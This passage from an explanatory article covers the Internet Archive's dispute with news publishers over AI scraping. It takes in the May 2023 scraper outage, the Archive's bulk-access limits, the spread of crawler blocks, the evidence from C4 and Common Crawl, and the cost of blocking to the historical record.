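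Macpherson and Tumadóttir say that AI companies now take material for free and sign exclusive deals for the best of it, while publishers respond with blocks, lawsuits and licences of their own. They warn that the result may benefit large AI developers and rights holders "while shutting out everybody else". They propose principles for repairing the exchange and think policymakers may have to make both groups change.

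This diagnosis is more convincing than the Archive's 2023 warning alone. The Archive gave good reasons to think licensing would concentrate power, but free use can also concentrate it, because the companies with the most computing power can do the most with free text. If "many winners" includes authors, someone still has to find a way to pay them that start-ups can afford.

### Can copyright be both adequate and in need of rebuilding?

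Kahle's call to "re-architect" copyright seems to contradict what the Archive told the Copyright Office in 2023, that AI needed no new copyright law. Much of the conflict disappears if he was talking about the book trade and the Archive's staff were talking about AI training. A person can think that fair use already covers training and also want a law that lets libraries own and lend e-books, with authors earning money from the sales.

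The Internet Archive has also asked for new copyright law before, saying in its 2010 brief that federal legislation was the best way to deal with orphan works. In 2023 it objected to new restrictions on AI, which are different from a law that gives libraries more freedom.

The two positions conflict if Kahle wants AI companies to pay authors for training. Where training is fair use, a developer owes authors nothing, so Congress would have to create a new duty to pay. Congress could, for example, charge large AI companies a levy, exempt small ones and share the money among authors. That might suit a game with many winners better than private licences would, but it would be the kind of new law the Archive said AI didn't need.

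In the interviews where Kahle discusses paying authors, he talks about selling books. He doesn't say whether an AI company should pay to learn from those books, though he may have a view.

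## How may AI companies collect from the Archive, and who bears the cost?

Kahle welcomes programs that copy the Archive's public-domain texts in bulk, as long as they leave the site working for everyone else. The Archive is much stricter about saved web pages. Even so, since 2025 hundreds of news sites have moved to block its crawlers because they fear AI companies will get their articles from the Wayback Machine.

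### The outage of May 2023

On Sunday 28 May 2023, someone began requesting the Archive's OCR files, the plain text of its scanned pages, tens of thousands of times a second. The requests came from 64 virtual hosts (rented computers) on Amazon's cloud service. They brought the whole site down for about an hour, until engineers blocked the 64 addresses. A couple of hours later, another 64 addresses did the same thing, and engineers took about another hour to block them.

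Kahle described the incident on the Archive's blog under the title "Let us serve you, but don't bring us down". The files were in the public domain, so nobody needed permission to copy them, and he didn't object to the copying. He asked bulk users to start slowly and build up, to email the Archive before beginning a large project, and to write in if they were blocked instead of just starting again.

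The speed was also unnecessary. A program that fetched ten text files a second would download the Archive's 2.5 million public-domain books in about three days, and other visitors would probably never notice.

Kahle did not blame an AI company in his post. The Archive had blamed one in a tweet, but then wrote that the culprit "may not have been an AI company, maybe just an eager user", according to The Desk's *Scrapers briefly cause outage at Internet Archive*. Graham later told Nieman Lab that the Archive had reached the people responsible. They apologised, stopped and made a donation, he said in a passage that a reader quoted below his Techdirt article. Newsjunkie also says it was an AI company but doesn't name it, and its identity does not seem to be public.

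The incident left the Archive's other users without the site for about two hours, and its engineers spent a Sunday afternoon on a holiday weekend dealing with it. Graham didn't say how large the donation was.

### What the Archive allows in bulk

Websites use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit which pages, but crawlers can ignore it. In January 2026, the Archive's file contained the words "Please crawl our files" and a request to do so responsibly. It did not disallow any crawlers, including those of the major AI companies, according to the Nieman Lab passage quoted below Graham's article.

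The Wayback Machine is less open than that invitation suggests. "Generally speaking, we don't make material available in bulk," Graham said on an Internet Archive podcast in 2026. The public generally can't download the files that hold the saved pages and can only open individual pages through what he called the "thin straw" of the Wayback Machine. The Archive also limits how quickly a visitor can make requests and works with Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, to spot bots.

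For some publishers, including the New York Times, the Archive has switched off a feature that lists a site's saved addresses. This makes scraping harder because a scraper needs to know which addresses to request. By contrast, the Archive packages its collection of US government pages and offers it in bulk to researchers and others.

Graham says in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) that the Archive's terms permit use of its collections only for scholarship or research. This restriction is loose, since an AI company could easily describe training a model as research.

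It is unclear whether the Archive supplies data to any AI company under contract. Kahle spoke of working with "responsible AI companies" in his fact-checking proposal, but he didn't name a price or say what would make a company responsible.

The Archive's defences against scrapers also inconvenience readers. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* complained of being locked out, sometimes for two hours or more, after opening a handful of saved pages. This is only one complaint, and AI companies aren't the only reason for the defences, which the Archive also strengthened after cyberattacks in 2024. But limits strict enough to stop a slow scraper will probably also block some historians.

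### How publishers came to block the Archive

Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025 because of concerns about AI (Fortune, 2026). That year, USA Today Co., the largest US newspaper group, added two crawler names associated with the Archive to its papers' robots.txt files.

The New York Times went further. It told Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, which means using technical measures to keep them out, not just asking them to stay away. It also added one of the crawlers to its robots.txt file at the end of 2025.

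The Guardian chose a milder approach after its access logs showed that the Archive often crawled its site. It removed its material from the Archive's API, which lets programs request data directly, and filtered its articles out of the Wayback Machine's interface, where its home pages and topic pages still appear. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the Guardian does not block the crawler itself. The Archive may therefore still be saving articles that readers can't easily find.

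In January 2026, Deck and Tameez, who write for Nieman Lab, found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers. By May they had found 382, of which 342 were local. Many belonged to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers, including McClatchy and Tribune Publishing.

These figures probably exaggerate how fast the blocking spread. Between the two counts, the journalists added another crawler, Heritrix, to their list and checked more sites by hand, so some of the extra blocks may have been there already. Some blocks may also have no effect, because Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use three of the crawler names that people associate with it. Deck and Tameez counted sites that disallow one of the three, reasoning that publishers believe it belongs to the Archive. WIRED's figure of 23 major news sites counts those that block another of the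 three. So the counts are better evidence of what publishers want than of how many pages the Archive has lost.

Graham says very few news organisations have acted like the Times, and that most are happy for the Archive to save their work. As evidence, he cites a project that provides free archiving to "more than 300 local newsrooms". That number seems to be a target, since the project began with 33 newsrooms and aims to train 300 by the end of 2027, according to Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive*. He has firmer support from individual journalists, hundreds of whom signed a public letter backing the Wayback Machine. Graham (2026) thanked them in May in *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine*.

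No major publisher appears to have lifted its block or announced a settlement with the Archive since then. The Archive mentioned neither when it updated its FAQ about the blocking in late June. In October the New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Publishers organising to control access to their articles seem unlikely to reopen them to the Archive without some assurance about AI.

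### The publishers' case

A newspaper can tell OpenAI's crawler to stay off its website, but that instruction doesn't cover copies of its articles saved in the Archive. When an AI company requests those copies, the Archive's robots.txt applies instead. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* identifies this mismatch as the root of the dispute. In January the Archive's robots.txt allowed every crawler, so newspapers had to rely on the Archive's other defences.

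Like Reddit, publishers worry that free copies will undercut the licences they sell. Techdirt founder Mike Masnick thinks the blocks are a serious mistake, but on the podcast he explained them as part of publishers' negotiations with AI companies.

The Guardian's head of licensing, Robert Hahn, worried mainly about the Archive's API. He said AI companies look for structured databases, and the API "would have been an obvious place to plug their own machines into". He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data is less well organised. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine an amazing resource, but worried that anything put there would reach smaller developers, "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI", as well as the big companies.

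The New York Times said the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access" to its articles. That is an exaggeration, given the limits Graham describes.

Publishers that feel misled by Common Crawl, another non-profit, also have some reason to be wary of the Archive. Common Crawl copies billions of web pages and gives them away in bulk. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic reported that it had "opened a back door" through which AI companies trained on paywalled news articles, and that it appeared to be lying to publishers about this, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*. The Archive doesn't hand out its saved news pages in this way.

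### How much have AI companies taken through the Archive?

The best evidence that AI models have been trained on saved pages comes from C4, a Google dataset that The Washington Post analysed in 2023. C4 contains text from 15 million websites, and developers used it to train Google's T5 and Meta's LLaMA. Newsjunkie says Google trained its models partly on archived pages from the Internet Archive.

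But Google did not need to visit the Archive to get them. It made C4 by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot of the web, which probably already included the Archive's pages. A saved article can therefore end up in a model's training data even if no AI company visits the Wayback Machine, which supports the publishers' case. However, this is not evidence that Google or Meta used the Archive to get around anyone's block. C4 also dates from 2019, years before news sites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers.

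The Archive's share of C4 was probably small. The Post's team explained in Storybench that the 1,000 largest sites together supplied only 8 percent of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), an average of less than 0.01 percent each. The Archive may have supplied several times that average, but its share would still be tiny.

There is even less evidence of direct scraping. No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and The Guardian said it had documented no such case. Graham concludes that the publishers' concerns are "understandable, but unfounded". According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, he reasons that any danger comes from companies taking pages out through the Archive's interfaces, which the Archive controls and limits, rather than from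 its crawlers saving the pages.

"Unproven" would be fairer than "unfounded". A company that copies an article from the Wayback Machine contacts the Archive's servers, so the newspaper's own logs would not record the copying. The Archive might see the traffic without knowing who was behind it. In 2023 it could not tell at first whether an AI company or an eager user was scraping it, even though the scraper made no effort to be discreet. A reader commented under Graham's article that people can reduce scraping but not stop it completely.

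It still seems unlikely that AI companies have taken much recent news from the Archive, because they have easier and faster sources. Common Crawl offers its copies in bulk, and some crawlers evade websites' defences. One commenter on Masnick's article, who runs several sites, described AI crawlers getting past each new block by switching to other clouds and then to home internet connections.

AI companies would have more reason to use the Archive for pages that no longer exist anywhere else. The Post could not categorise about a third of the websites in C4, mostly because they had since disappeared. Blocks that publishers impose now do little to protect old pages unless the publishers also get the Archive to hide the copies it already has, as has happened with the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper.

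### What blocking costs

EFF compares the blocks to a newspaper refusing to let libraries keep copies. News sites edit and delete stories, sometimes without telling anyone, and a saved copy may be the only record of what they first published. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive. Newspapers depend on it too. Graham said a senior researcher at the New York Times had thanked him for material the paper could no longer find in its own archives.

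Kahle made the same argument more briefly to Nieman Lab, saying that if publishers limit libraries like his, the public "will have less access to the historical record". He did not mention scrapers in that remark.

The Archive was never a complete record. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 had disappeared a decade later, and an Archive data scientist calculated that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15 percent of the pages that vanished in Pew's study. Most lost pages are therefore lost for reasons other than the blocks. But the blocks affect professional journalism, and Masnick worries that historians will find plenty of content farms and conspiracy sites from 2025 and much less of the New York Times.

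EFF also says the law protecting web archives is well established. That is more convincing for copyright than for getting past a block. Kendra Albert, a technology and media lawyer, said on the podcast that scraping cases often depend on other laws, such as the federal anti-hacking statute and the ban on circumventing technical protections. Under these laws, judges pay much less attention to why somebody copied a page. The Archive might have a good fair use defence for keeping a Times article and still be in legal trouble if it bypassed the paper's blocks to get it. Archivists use the same tools as commercial scrapers, so rulings against scrapers could restrict archivists too.

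Albert also pointed out that websites pay for the traffic crawlers create, and that a small site may be unable to tell one bot from another. Blocking all bots is then the cheapest choice. The Archive adds to this traffic too, saving more than a billion addresses a day by Graham's count.

The commenter who runs several sites suggested a compromise in which publishers would send the Archive a private feed of their articles, and it would keep them closed for some years. Historians would eventually get the record, and AI companies would not get current news from it. But reporters checking whether a headline or a politician's statement had recently changed would also have to wait. Graham says the Archive is working with publishers on technical solutions, though he hasn't said whether a delay is one of them.
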